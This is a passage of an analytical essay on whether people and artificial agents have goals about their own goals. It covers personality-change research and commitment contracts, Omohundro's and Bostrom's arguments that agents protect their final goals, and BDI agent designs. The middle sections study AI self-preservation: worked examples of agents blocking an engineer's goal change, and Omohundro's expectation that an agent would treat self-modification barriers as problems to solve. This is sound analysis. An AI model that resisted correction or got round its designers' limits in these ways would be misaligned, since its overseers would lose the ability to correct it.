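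Longer studies that leave people alone have mostly found that wanting to change one's personality doesn't predict change. *Want to Change Your Personality?* (Blue, 2020) describes one by Erica Baranski and colleagues, who surveyed about 500 adults and 360 students and deliberately had no contact with them until the follow-up, a year later for the adults and six months later for the students. Wanting to change didn't predict change in the desired direction in either group, and the students who most wanted to be conscientious had become less so. Lücke and colleagues followed 382 adults in Germany for two years and found that wanting to change generally didn't predict change there either. Thinking the change was important or feasible didn't consistently help.

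The participants in the German study also kept diaries of each day's most memorable experience, for 44 days on average. Once the researchers accounted for how extraverted people already were, those who wanted to be more extraverted reported no more sociable situations than anyone else. Lücke and colleagues point out that a personality goal has no fixed end point, unlike the goal of owning a house. Someone who wants to be outgoing has to keep socializing.

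In *You Have to Follow Through*, Hudson, Briley and colleagues (2018) offered people behavioural challenges to help them change a trait. Completing the challenges predicted change, but merely accepting them did not. *Volitional personality trait change* describes two randomised experiments in which one intervention failed, but another that taught people to plan specifically when and how to act helped them change.

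More structured help has larger effects. In a randomised trial with 1,523 people, participants used a smartphone coaching app for three months to change a trait they had chosen. People who wanted more of a trait gained 0.52 standard deviations by their own ratings, and 0.35 by the ratings of friends, relatives and partners. People who wanted less of a trait also thought they had succeeded, but the observers saw no significant change. The gains lasted for at least three months after the coaching ended, but the comparison group got the app after one month, so there was no untreated group to compare the later results with.

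*A systematic review of personality trait change through intervention* (2017) combined 207 studies, mostly of clinical treatment, and found an average change of 0.37 standard deviations over about 24 weeks. In 2024, Peter Haehner, Amanda Wright and Wiebke Bleidorn reviewed newer research on deliberate change. *Personality intervention affects emotional stability and extraversion similarly* (Küchler, Borgdorf and colleagues, 2025) summarises recent reviews as showing that interventions work and that intending to change is often not enough on its own.

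This result counts against the idea that goals about oneself direct ordinary conduct. People can change when they act on the wish to change, but without a coach or a weekly survey, most apparently don't act on it enough to make a difference. On the four tests, the wish may last, but it has very little effect on which actions they choose.

### Few people set out to become more moral

Moral traits are a better place to look for goals about goals, because becoming more compassionate or honest involves caring about different things. In *Do People Want to Be More Moral?*, Sun and Goodwin (2020) asked 800 people how much they wanted to change each of their traits, and asked 958 people who knew them well how much they wanted the first group to change. Both groups were less interested in changing traits such as honesty, compassion and fairness than traits such as anxiety, sociability and productiveness,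 even after the researchers adjusted for how much of each trait people already had.

One possible explanation is that people protect their moral traits because they consider them central to who they are. *What's In It for Me?* (2025), by Jessie Sun and Jonathan Berman, calls this the identity-continuity hypothesis and tests it against several others in four studies with just under 1,000 participants in Britain. They report that neither a trait's centrality nor beliefs about how hard it would be to change explained the pattern. People saw less wrong with their morals to begin with, and they thought other improvements would do more for their happiness and for achieving their goals.

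The last finding bears directly on whether people have goals about their goals. The people in these studies particularly wanted to improve traits, such as intelligence and efficiency, that would help them get what they already wanted. Marta's wish to be more efficient is an example, because she would be changing herself to achieve her present goals without changing the goals themselves.

In *How and Why People Want to Be More Moral*, 1,818 participants each described one change that would make them more moral, and compassion was the most common answer. Because the researchers asked for a moral change, the answers don't show how many people were already trying to make one.

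### Paying to restrict one's later choices

To find out whether people want to protect their plans, economists have looked at what people will pay for. In a commitment contract, a person agrees to lose money, or access to it, if she doesn't do what she now intends. Marta might give a friend £100, which the friend keeps if Marta misses more than two runs this month. If she succeeds, she only gets her own money back. Unlike a pledge to give to charity, which relies on her word, this arrangement puts her savings at risk.

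In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin offered 710 customers of a bank in the Philippines a savings account that they couldn't draw on until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. The account paid no extra interest, but 28% opened one. After a year, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among customers offered the account than in a control group.

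In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (2010), Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered smokers an account whose balance would go to charity if they failed a urine test after six months. Only 11% accepted. Smokers who got the offer, whether or not they accepted, were about 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who didn't get it, and a similar difference remained in a surprise test at 12 months. If the whole effect came from the 11% who signed, the contract raised their chance of passing by about 27 percentage points (0.03/0.11), a large effect for a habit that is so hard to break.

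These contracts can also do harm. In another Philippine experiment, which Anett John described in *When Commitment Fails* (2020), people chose their own savings plan and penalty for missing payments. Average savings rose, but 55% of those who signed up defaulted and paid the penalty.

In *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2022), Mariana Carrera, Heather Royer and colleagues tested whether everyone who takes such a contract foresees a change in her preferences and wants to guard against it. They studied 1,248 members of a gym. In one kind of offer, members chose between $80 for certain and a contract that paid $80 only if they made at least 12 visits in four weeks. For a member who thinks she has an 80% chance of making 12 visits, choosing the contract costs $16 on average (20% of $80). She should take it only if the extra visits it would lead her to make are worth more than $16 to her now.

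Many people took the contracts to go to the gym more, and they exercised more as a result. But Carrera and colleagues also offered contracts that paid out only if people went *less* often than a set number of times, and about half of those who took a contract to go more also took one to go less. Taking both is hard to explain as an attempt to protect a plan. Some people may have misunderstood the offer, chosen carelessly, wanted to please the experimenters or been overconfident. Taking a contract was also only weakly related to measures of self-control problems, and demand for the contracts fell when the researchers made people more aware of such problems.

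So the take-up figures from earlier experiments probably overstate how many people wanted to bind themselves, though it is unclear by how much, since none of those experiments offered the opposite contract. Refusals are also ambiguous, because someone who badly wants to stop smoking may know herself well enough to expect to lose her deposit, and turn the contract down for that reason.

Even a sincere commitment contract usually protects an ordinary goal, as Marta's resolution to run does. Signing one passes the fourth test, but the contract ends after four weeks. It also protects only what the person does, so it would have worked even if a gym member kept going but complained about every visit.

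### Do people guard the values they have?

If people had a standing goal of keeping their present values, they should be wary of anything likely to change those values. Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008), in *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals*, asked young, healthy people whether they would take drugs to enhance their own traits. They were much more reluctant to enhance traits they considered fundamental to the self, such as social comfort, than less fundamental ones, such as concentration. Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008) lists reflexes and rote memory as the least fundamental traits, and empathy and kindness as the most. People mentioned authenticity most often as a concern.

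Kindness is partly a matter of what a person cares about, so reluctance to enhance it looks like evidence that people guard their values. But when an advertisement said a drug would *enable* the person's fundamental self instead of enhancing it, people were no more reluctant to enhance fundamental traits than other ones. If they had been protecting their present traits, the wording shouldn't have mattered so much, because the drug would have changed the same traits either way. They may have been protecting an idea of their true self, which need not match how they are now.

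Not everyone sees a change in a central trait as a loss. In five studies, Molouki and Bartels (2017) found that people expected improvements to disrupt their sense of being the same person less than worsening or unspecified changes would. Together with Sun and Berman's results, this suggests that people in the 2008 experiments were put off partly by the pill itself. People who would refuse a drug for kindness might be happy to become kinder through volunteering. The drugs in those experiments were also hypothetical.

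Another reason people might not guard their values is that they don't expect them to change. Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson argued this in *The End of History Illusion* (2013), using data from more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some participants reported how much their personality, values or tastes had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change over the next ten. At every age, people remembered more change than people ten years younger predicted. In a smaller study, people said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years, but only $80 to see a concert now by their favourite band from ten years ago.

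Most of this evidence compares different people and relies on memory to measure past change, so the 40-year-olds may have exaggerated how much they had changed while the 30-year-olds predicted correctly. Quoidbach and colleagues checked this for personality against a survey that had tested the same people twice, about ten years apart, and concluded that people had predicted too little change. They had no such check for values.

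The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised a subtler objection. Suppose Marta thinks that in ten years she is equally likely to care about money one point more or one point less than she does now. Her best single forecast is that she will care as much as she does now. Someone who reads that forecast as a prediction of no change will accuse her of an illusion, although she expects to change and just doesn't know in which direction.

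Newer research avoids this problem by measuring beliefs about change in general. In *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026), 887 Americans rated how much 25 characteristics change on average between ages 15 and 90. They thought the Big Five traits changed less than nearly everything else. But in data on 166,971 people in four countries, average changes in these traits were as large as those in characteristics such as life satisfaction, income and self-esteem, and often larger. This supports the view that people underestimate change in personality, but traits are not values, and the participants were rating the population rather than their own futures.

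If people do underestimate how much their values will change, we can't infer much from how little they do to protect them. A man who never worries about losing his values may not mind losing them, or may never have thought that he could. If Marta had been sure that working at the bank wouldn't make her want the money, she could have taken the summer job and still cared just as much about staying the same.

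### How people pick goals when nobody picks for them

People also have to choose among new goals, and they may follow a consistent rule. *A goal-centric outlook on learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023) reviews how they choose. People tend to return to tasks at which they have succeeded, and they copy goals from others, so a student may decide on medicine partly because her friends have. Before committing to a goal, they weigh its likely drawbacks against its likely benefits. Some researchers therefore argue that choosing a goal is the same kind of decision as choosing a means. If they are right, the student could choose a specialty the same way she chooses lunch, without a separate goal about goals.

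Experimenters nearly always tell participants what to aim at, which makes this question hard to study. In *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning*, Molinaro, Colas and colleagues (2024) let 175 undergraduates choose their own goals in an online game where they played alchemists. On each of 144 turns, a player picked one of six potions and guessed which ingredients to add and in what order. The flask filled only if the guess was right. Players earned nothing for making a potion.

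Earlier work had suggested that people choose tasks on which they are improving. But players could fail at a potion many times and still be getting closer, like someone working through the combinations of a lock. The researchers called this "latent" learning progress, and measured how far a player still was from solving potion *g* by the share of possible sequences she hadn't tried:

*D(g) = 1 − (sequences tried) / (sequences possible)*

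Once she had solved it, *D* was zero. The model combined this distance with *S(g)*, her recent rate of success at the potion, and turned the result into a probability of choosing it:

*V(g) = −4 × S(g) − 3 × D(g)*

*P(g) = exp V(g) / Σ exp V*

The weights of −4 and −3 are rounded, but close to the averages that fitted the players' choices. Suppose a player can choose a red, blue or green potion. She has tried 18 of the 24 sequences for red and 6 of the 24 for blue, without success, and she can already make green every time. The values of red, blue and green are −0.75, −2.25 and −4, so under the model she would pick red, the one she is closest to working out, about 79% of the time, blue 18% and green 3%.

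This model fit about 63% of the players best, while a model based on visible improvement was best for only 12%. For another 22%, the best model added a preference about potions whose recipes built on one another. Many players stuck with one potion until they had solved it, a few kept making the same one or two that they were good at, and some followed no obvious plan. All the players chose their goals from a menu, however, whereas people outside the laboratory often have to invent theirs.

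### Is a rule for choosing goals itself a goal?

The rule in the alchemy game selects goals quite reliably. On a loose definition, anyone who follows it has a goal about goals, which is to pursue whichever goals they are closest to solving. But only some of the players seemed aware of their strategy when they described how they had played, and the others may never have thought about potions in those terms.

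A person can probably have a goal without being aware of it. Marta may have tried for years to make her father proud without ever putting it into words, and it would be odd to deny that this was one of her goals. It matters more how someone would respond to learning that she had departed from the rule. Suppose an experimenter shows a player that she has been choosing nearly solved potions and would learn all six recipes sooner in a different order. If she was trying to learn as much as possible, she has made a mistake by her own standards and should want to correct it. If she shrugs and says she likes finishing things, the rule describes her taste. Neither response would show that she was aiming to have goals of a certain kind. She may have wanted to learn the recipes, or enjoyed solving them, and chosen her goals accordingly.

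This is also why endorsing a rule isn't quite enough. A player might hear about the rule, approve of it and carry on as before. Her approval is an attitude to how she chooses, like a second-order desire, but it has not yet changed what she chooses. The rule would become a goal about goals if she began to use it, for instance by giving up a potion she liked because she had nothing left to learn from it.

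Without a requirement like this, a toddler who drops each toy when it bores her would count as having a goal about goals, and so would a rat that looks for water after eating.

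## Must a capable agent have one fixed top goal?

People do little to guard their values against change, but many writers on AI safety expect a capable artificial agent to guard its goals closely. They usually picture it with a fixed top goal, a single unchanging goal that determines everything else it does. This assumes both that the goal won't change and that there is only one, though an agent could fit either description without the other. It might keep several goals forever, or have one goal at a time and replace each with a new one.

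### Why an agent might protect its goals

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost all self-improving systems would protect their goals from modification. In the transcript of a talk about the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he imagines an agent that loves books. If an arsonist gave it the goal of burning them, the agent would later work against what it wants today, so it already has a reason to stop the arsonist from changing its goals.

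The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the argument more generally in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It needs four premises:

1. The agent has a final goal that concerns the future.
2. What the agent does later depends on the goals it has then.
3. If its final goal changes, it will do less for its present goal, so less of what it now wants will come about.
4. The agent can foresee this, and it judges the change by the goal it has now.

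If all four premises hold, the agent has a reason to prevent the change. It may expect to be content with the new goal, but premise 4 makes that irrelevant. Paul left open whether someone deciding whether to have a child should use her present values or her later ones, but Omohundro and Bostrom assume that an agent uses its present ones.

The conclusion covers only final goals. Bostrom expects an intelligent agent to change its subgoals routinely as it learns more. The agent also has only a reason to resist changes to its final goals, and other considerations might outweigh that reason. He dislikes Omohundro's word "drive" for such a reason, since nobody would normally say that people have a drive to fill in their tax returns, though most have a good reason to.

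He also lists situations in which an agent might change its final goals on purpose. If others can inspect its goals, it may get better deals by making it a final goal to honour its commitments. Others may also care what its goals are, which could give it a reason to change them to please those others. It may discard part of a complicated goal if that part takes more resources to store than its value justifies. It may also have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent that acts from compassion, and would then welcome a change that made it more compassionate. Omohundro calls his own list of exceptions, which partly overlaps with Bostrom's, "odd cases". But goals about one's own goals wouldn't be an odd case among people if people often had them.

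### Three agents and one offer

Premise 1 matters most. Suppose three software agents each transcribe 50 old letters a day for an archive. On Monday morning, an engineer proposes to make all three care only about sorting photographs. A slower program would take over each agent's letters and transcribe 10 a day. Each agent could block the change, but doing so would take it half a day.

The first agent values an outcome, which is the number of letters transcribed by the end of a project with 100 working days left. The strength of its reason to resist, *R*, is the difference between the two futures by its present goal:

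*R = V(keep) − V(change) = (50 × 100) − (10 × 100) = 4,000 letters*

Blocking the engineer would lose the agent 25 letters but gain it 40 for each day left in the project, so it should block the engineer. This reason to block weakens daily and disappears when the project ends, but it would never disappear if the project had no end date.

The second agent values doing a good job of transcribing the letter in front of it. It scores each action it could take now from 0 to 10 on how good it is as transcription, and gives no weight to what it will do tomorrow. Careful work on the letter scores 9. Arguing with the engineer scores 0 because it isn't transcription, so the agent has no reason to resist the engineer or to help. But if doing a letter well includes finishing it, the agent does have a reason to delay the engineer for a few minutes.

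This result depends on the agent valuing the activity itself, not the amount of it. An agent that wanted to do as much good transcribing as possible over its lifetime would have much the same reason to resist as the first agent. Grietzer's rule for kindness falls in between because it gives the agent's later conduct some weight, up to a limit.

The third agent has promised an archivist 200 letters by Friday evening. Suppose it values keeping the promise at 100 points and thinks it has a 95% chance of doing so if nobody interferes. If its goal changes on Monday, the slower program will finish only 50 letters by Friday and the promise will be broken, so *R* is 95 points. The letters take four of the five days, so the agent has time to spend half a day blocking the change. But asking the engineer to wait until Saturday would work just as well. If the archivist released it from the promise, it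 would immediately lose its reason to block or delay the change.

| Reason to resist, on each agent's own scale | Monday | Saturday | After 50 working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values an outcome | 4,000 letters | 3,800 letters | 2,000 letters |
| Values an activity | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Has made a promise | 95 points | 0 | 0 |

Whether a promise gives an agent reason to resist a change also depends on what the agent cares about. If someone locked Marta in her flat on Friday morning, few people would say she had broken her word to her father. Similarly, an agent that cared only about not breaking its word might refuse to agree to the change but have no reason to fight an engineer who made it anyway.

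The zeros for the promising agent assume that it treats the promise as settled after Friday. Bostrom points out that even an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips could keep counting them forever, because each count makes it slightly more certain that it has succeeded. An agent that wanted to be as sure as possible that it had kept its promise could have a reason to avoid being changed after Friday, so that it could keep checking. A deadline therefore limits resistance only if the agent stops caring about the task once it is done.

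### People as a counterexample

In the 2022 post that asked why writers assume fixed goals, nostalgebraist described the assumed structure as a wrapper, an outermost loop that selects which of the agent's abilities to use in pursuit of the top goal. Using an ability can involve pursuing a subgoal, such as winning a game of chess, but nothing inside the wrapper can change the top goal.

nostalgebraist doubted that people work this way. People can reason carefully about how to reach a goal, but nostalgebraist considered this one of the abilities they draw on, and saw no sign that a single goal decides when they use it. People also seek power less than such a structure would lead one to expect.

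In the comments below the post, nostalgebraist gave several examples of people whose goals had changed. Some people eat meat until they come to care about animals. Others organise their lives around serving God and then lose their faith. A mathematician may have a lifelong passion for a subject she had never heard of as a child. New parents sometimes find a kind of value in their children that they couldn't have understood beforehand, and some people have children partly because they expect and want this change. nostalgebraist also once felt strongly about finding the one true ethical theory, but gradually lost that feeling and came to care more about particular instances of harm.

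These examples vary in strength. Someone who loses her faith may have kept her deepest aims and changed only her beliefs about how to serve them. The mathematician may always have wanted absorbing work. People's approval of their own past changes is also weak evidence that they would have agreed to them beforehand, because they judge by the values they have now. Omohundro's book-lover, for example, would approve of burning books after the arsonist had changed its goals.

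The parents are the best example, since some see the change coming and choose it. Bostrom suggests that such people may already want to become someone who cares about another person for that person's own sake. Or they may want to be parents and accept the change in their goals as part of that. Either way, they judge the change by their present goals, as premise 4 requires. But premise 3 fails, because for them a change of goals is a way to get what they already want.

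Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, replied to nostalgebraist that agents with unstable goals tend to make themselves stable. Roughly, an agent whose goals drift will sometimes have goals about the future. If it can modify itself, it may then act to stop the drift, and afterwards it has no reason to start drifting again. This could matter even if agents seldom did it. An agent with a 2% chance each year of making its goals permanent would have about a 64% chance of doing so within 50 years (1 − 0.98⁵⁰).

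But the chance has to be above zero, and the archive's second agent would never fix its goals because it doesn't care which goals it has tomorrow. Bensinger's reply also leaves open how many goals an agent would have when it stopped changing them.

Quintin Pope, a machine learning researcher, suggested that values depend on the situation. Marta might care mostly about precision on the ward, comfort at her father's flat and winning at cards. No value would rank above the others, and she could be very capable in each setting. She might still resist a change that removed one of these values, but perhaps only in situations where she has it in mind.

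Another participant argued that people do have a fixed goal: homeostasis, or keeping the body within a healthy range. He copied nostalgebraist's description of the wrapper, replacing the top goal with homeostasis. People pull their hands away from hot stoves, crave salt when they lack it, and work for wages partly so they can eat. Nobody is likely to talk them out of wanting food or shelter.

Others replied that some people starve themselves to death or become martyrs, which suggests that homeostasis has the same standing as their other reasons. He conceded that he had overstated the claim, but maintained that homeostasis is much harder to change than most of what people pursue. He is probably right, but a goal can be hard to change and still not direct everything else. Hunger makes Marta eat lunch, but it doesn't determine whether she becomes a surgeon, because she could satisfy it in almost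 any career.

### Does a rational agent need a single scale?

Omohundro argues separately that capable agents would come to act as if they had one overall goal. Suppose someone prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. She could drive in circles for ever, spending money on each leg and never becoming better off by her own standards. Competitors would also learn to exploit her. Omohundro expects a self-improving system to look for such weaknesses in itself and remove them before anyone can exploit them, as long as this doesn't take too many resources. It would then act as if it were maximising a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome according to how desirable it is.

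Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reply that an agent can avoid exploitation without being able to rank everything. Suppose Marta can't say whether a post near her father is better or worse than a surgical post in another city, and a £1,000 bonus wouldn't settle it. She has an offer of the nearby post with the bonus, and agrees to swap it for the surgical post because she doesn't prefer the one she has. If she then agrees to swap the surgical post for the nearby one without the bonus, she ends up with the nearby post but loses the £1,000.

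She can avoid this loss by never accepting an offer that is worse than one she has already turned down. Since she gave up the nearby post with the bonus, she refuses the same post without it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues credit Elliott Thornley with the idea and Sami Petersen with a formal version of it. To follow the rule, she has to remember what she has refused, but she doesn't have to decide how many pounds living near her father is worth.

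They also argue that a utility function may reveal little about an agent even when it fits the agent's behaviour. An "agent" that does nothing fits some utility function, just as we can redescribe any of Marta's promises as an outcome she wants. Many utility functions are also so hard to compute that even a very powerful agent could only approximate them.

They object more broadly to treating preferences as basic. They propose that people often evaluate their options in several separate ways, then try to weigh these evaluations against each other before deciding. Marta might rate each post on the quality of its training, what it would let her do for her father and how interesting the work was. Weighing these ratings may give her a preference or leave her without one. Her preference can therefore change without her values changing. If her father moved to the other city, she would prefer the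 surgical post for the same reasons that had made her hesitate.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give promises as an example of what a common way of representing goals leaves out. In reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from numerical rewards, designers usually score a whole course of action by adding up a reward *R* for each action *a* in each state *s*:

*U = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ)*

On Friday morning, the current state might include Marta, her car and her father's appointment. If it doesn't record what she said on Monday, the formula must give the drive the same reward whether or not she promised it. The formula can represent the promise if a designer thinks to add it to the state.

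If this is right, capable agents can avoid obvious mistakes without a single scale. Some may adopt one anyway. For example, a company that sold an automated trading system would have good reason to give it a consistent way to compare profits and risks. But that design choice wouldn't show that every capable agent needs such a scale for everything.

### Identities as the outermost loop

If people don't have a single top goal, something else has to explain why their lives are as coherent as they are. In *On Goal-Models*, Ngo (2026) suggests that they are mostly trying to maintain their ideas of who they are. He replaces utility functions with "goal-models", which represent how someone wants the world to be, much as a world-model represents how she thinks it is. An architect who wants to build a great cathedral has a detailed sense of how its parts should fit together, but she might be unable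 to say how much better one flawed cathedral would be than another, or what chance of a good one she would trade for a guaranteed mediocre one. On Ngo's account, she keeps doing whatever seems to bring her closer to her ideal.

This works best when she is already fairly close to her goal. Ngo borrows a distinction between control and selection from the AI researcher Abram Demski. A rocket locked on to a target controls its course by checking whether it is on track and correcting any error. A teenager who hopes to run a large company is too far from that goal to work this way, and has to select among plans.

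But people also need some basis for choosing goals. Ngo proposes that it comes from another control process, in which they adjust their lives to fit ideas such as "I'm a good person" or "I'm successful". They choose goals that fit these ideas, and sometimes ignore evidence that contradicts the ideas. This resembles the hierarchy Powers described, but with an identity at the top instead of a state such as being healthy.

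An identity can be very stable. According to one reply in the discussion of the post, identities come from whatever the brain rewarded in the past, and some people keep theirs even under torture. Someone with a stable identity would often protect her goals. If Marta thinks of herself as a doctor who puts patients first, she has a reason to refuse a job that would make her stop caring about them. But if she thinks of herself as open-minded, that identity may lead her to give up some of her goals when she hears a good argument.

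Ngo calls his idea inchoate and reports no evidence that people choose goals this way. If he is right, people's outermost loop holds something more stable than the goals it selects. But "I'm a good person" describes the sort of person Marta wants to be, and she can maintain it without thinking about her goals, so it isn't quite a goal about goals.

### Why people may tolerate changes in their goals

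The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes offers a different explanation, under which human openness to change gives us less reason to feel reassured about machines. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), he argues that a simple goal-seeking agent's desires about its own desires come from its other desires. Wanting something mainly makes the agent more likely to get it, so an agent that wants to cure cancer also has a reason to keep wanting to until it has succeeded.

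Byrnes thinks people's desires about their desires come mostly from a reward signal in the brain that he calls "Approval Reward". It makes people feel good when someone they care about approves of them, or when they imagine that approval. They therefore tend to endorse desires that would impress their friends and the people they admire. A person will be happy to change her mind if the people she wants to impress admire those who can.

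This signal could also explain how people pursue distant goals. Byrnes argues that someone saving for a car she will buy in three months usually gets a reward straight away, because she feels proud of saving and may tell her friends about it.

He adds in a note that approval can work in two ways. Pride in what she is doing now gives a person little reason to preserve her desires, so she is much like the archive's second agent. A wish to impress a particular person next month is a goal about the future, and it gives her the same kind of reason to preserve her desires as the first agent has.

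Byrnes's account of the brain is still a hypothesis, and he says the same of the cell groups he thinks are involved. It also doesn't predict that people will generally welcome changes in their goals. If all Marta's friends admired doctors who had never wanted to do anything else, the same reward would encourage her to protect her ambition. At most, the account explains why people's attitudes to changing their goals vary with their social circle.

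### From people to machines

If people lack a fixed top goal, a capable agent can lack one. This is the safest conclusion to draw from nostalgebraist's examples, and neither homeostasis nor identity seems to direct enough of what people do to overturn it. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018), the AI researcher Rohin Shah likewise notes that many people are goal-directed although their brains have no built-in goal that determines their actions. But the human example shows this only for agents about as capable as people, so someone could still argue that a far more capable agent would need a fixed top goal. Omohundro's argument about circular preferences doesn't establish that need if an agent can avoid exploitation without ranking everything.

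What training will produce is harder to infer from people. Byrnes expects it to depend on how developers build the system. Language models learn largely by imitating human writing, so they also display some of the behaviour he attributes to Approval Reward in people. Researchers disagree about whether this behaviour will last as the models improve, and he takes no side because he doesn't expect language models to reach general intelligence. He expects systems that rely mainly on reinforcement learning to lack anything like Approval Reward unless someone deliberately programs it in, which nobody yet knows how to do. Developers now train their strongest language models on human text and then with reinforcement learning, so the evidence from people may apply to only some of what these models learn.

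How a system behaves during training may not show which goals it has. Shah compares two programs that play noughts and crosses identically. One searches for the best move, while the other looks up each position in a table. If someone reverses the rules so that three in a row loses, the first program still plays perfectly and the second starts losing. An observer could tell which program was trying to win only by seeing them play under the new rules. Similarly, researchers can learn whether a language model protects its goals only by testing it in situations where someone might change those goals.

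Developers also have some choice about what to build. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that developers don't need to build systems with long-term goals that people would be happy to see pursued to the extreme. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that many systems already work within a narrow scope, such as theorem provers that stop when they find a proof or run out of time. But a commenter on Shah's post expected people to build agents better than humans at achieving goals, because such agents would be useful. The commenter also expected competitors to respond with similar agents. Competition could therefore produce agents with long-term goals even if intelligence doesn't require them.

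People provide the least evidence about which goals would last once an agent could modify itself. Marta can't edit her brain to make her love of medicine permanent, so her drifting goals don't show what she would do if she could. People's reluctance to take pills that would change their fundamental traits, described earlier, gives only a weak hint. A capable program might have much more control over itself, and Omohundro expects it to treat any barrier to self-modification that its designers set up as a problem to solve. Bensinger's reply to nostalgebraist is strongest here, because an agent that can edit its goals and cares about the distant future has both the means and a reason to stop them from changing.

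Even so, it might settle on more than one thing to pursue. Byrnes considers an agent that wants both *X* and *Y* and gets less extra value from each as it gets more of it. One such agent would maximise

*U = log X + log Y*

If the agent had ten hours and made progress on both at the same rate, it would spend five hours on each. It could get more *X* by giving up its wish for *Y*, but log *Y* falls without limit as *Y* approaches zero, so the result would be terrible by its present values. It would therefore keep both wishes. Although it has a single utility function, an observer would see two lasting goals and no third goal that they served.

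An agent's fixed top goal could also be a goal about its goals, such as Gloor's resolve to act on whatever values one would reach after long reflection. The agent would protect this resolve for the reason Omohundro and Bostrom give, since losing it would make the agent less likely to end up with those values. Yet it might give up almost any of its other goals if someone showed it that it wouldn't keep them on reflection. It would fit the wrapper structure and still have the openness to persuasion that nostalgebraist hoped for from agents without that structure.

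## How can activities, promises and outcomes be built into an artificial agent?

An agent without a fixed top goal still needs some representation of what it should do. Programmers have been building alternatives to such a goal since the 1980s, and the best-known came directly from Bratman's account of how people plan. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (1988), which Bratman wrote with David Israel and Martha Pollack, describes a design for a program that, like a person, has too little time to weigh every option and so relies on plans it has already made.

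### Beliefs, desires and intentions

In a belief-desire-intention (BDI) design, a program's beliefs are its record of how things are, its desires are things it could try to bring about, and its intentions are the desires it has settled on, together with plans for them. These words name data structures, so a program can have beliefs in this sense without having a mind.

Suppose Marta's father comes home from hospital to a household robot with a BDI program. When the doorbell rings, the program:

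1. adds to its beliefs that a parcel of medicine is at the door;
2. searches a library of ready-made plans for any that apply;
3. picks one, such as carrying the parcel to the kitchen, and makes it an intention;
4. carries out the next step and checks its sensors again;
5. removes the intention once the job is finished or hopeless.

While the robot has an intention, a filter screens out options that conflict with it, just as Marta's plan to drive on Friday ruled out the morning shift. Bratman and his colleagues added an override for anything important enough to make the robot reconsider its intention, such as a smoke alarm.

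### Four jobs for one robot

Programmers of belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents soon needed more than one type of goal. *Goal Representation for BDI Agent Systems* (2004), by Lars Braubach and colleagues, distinguishes goals to achieve a state, maintain a state and perform an activity. Promises need separate treatment because they involve somebody else. The computer scientist Munindar Singh represented a promise as a social commitment, which one agent owes to another even if the first agent has no matching goal.

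| Job | Type | Succeeds when | Ends when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the medicine on the kitchen table | Achieve a state | The medicine is there | It is there, or can't get there |
| Keep the living room at 19–22°C | Maintain a state | The temperature is in range, but this never completes the job | Someone cancels it, or a set period runs out |
| Read the newspaper aloud for half an hour | Perform an activity | The robot has done the reading | The half-hour is over, or the robot can't read on |
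| Ring Marta at eight if her father hasn't taken his tablets | Social commitment | The robot rings her on time | It rings, he takes the tablets, or Marta releases it |

Outcomes, activities and promises differ when a neighbour helps. If she carries the medicine in, the robot has nothing left to do. If she reads the news to Marta's father, he has heard it, but the robot still hasn't done its own reading. If she rings Marta about the tablets, Marta has the information, but the robot still owes Marta a call unless Marta says not to bother.

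A maintenance goal, such as keeping a room at 19°C or above, can work in two ways. The simplest program turns on the heating only after the temperature has dropped below 19°C. In *On Proactivity and Maintenance Goals* (2006), Simon Duff, James Harland and John Thangarajah proposed programs that also look ahead, so that a robot wouldn't open the windows on a freezing night.

A perform goal is the closest match to an activity such as Marta's running, but it leaves a lot out, including how well the activity is done. A robot with the goal of speaking to Marta's father for half an hour would succeed even if it mumbled. The programmer could add standards, such as speaking clearly and pausing when he wants to comment. Looking after him would be harder still to program, because it has no end point and its purpose is his welfare. A programmer could approximate it with maintenance goals for his temperature,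 meals and medicine, but a robot could meet all three without treating him as a person.

An agent can have a commitment without having the matching goal. If a robot has promised to ring Marta and a fault deletes its goal of doing so, she is still entitled to the call. The designer therefore has to connect the robot's records of commitments and goals, so that making a commitment creates a goal and dropping the goal sends Marta a warning.

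### When should the robot give up?

Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque gave the classic definition of a goal that lasts, in *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (1990). An agent has a persistent goal that *p* if all three of these conditions hold:

- it has the goal that *p* be true later;
- it believes that *p* is false now;
- it won't drop the goal until it believes either that *p* is true or that *p* will never be true.

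Cohen and Levesque called this kind of commitment fanatical. If Marta's father says he no longer wants the parcel, the robot must still bring it. They therefore defined a second version with an escape condition, *q*. If *q* is "he wants the parcel", the robot can also drop the goal when it believes that *q* is false.

Because these conditions depend on the agent's beliefs, a mistaken belief can make it drop a goal before achieving it. If the robot sees a cereal box on the table and mistakes it for the parcel, it will leave the medicine on the doormat. But a yes-or-no belief also lets the robot stop, unlike Bostrom's agent, which keeps recounting its paperclips.

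In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991), Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff compared three commitment strategies. Suppose the courier has taken the parcel back to the depot. A blindly committed robot keeps trying until it believes the parcel is on the table, so it may search the hall all night. A single-minded robot also stops if it no longer believes it can get the parcel there. An open-minded robot keeps its intention only while getting the parcel to the table is still one of its goals, so it also stops if Marta's father changes his mind.

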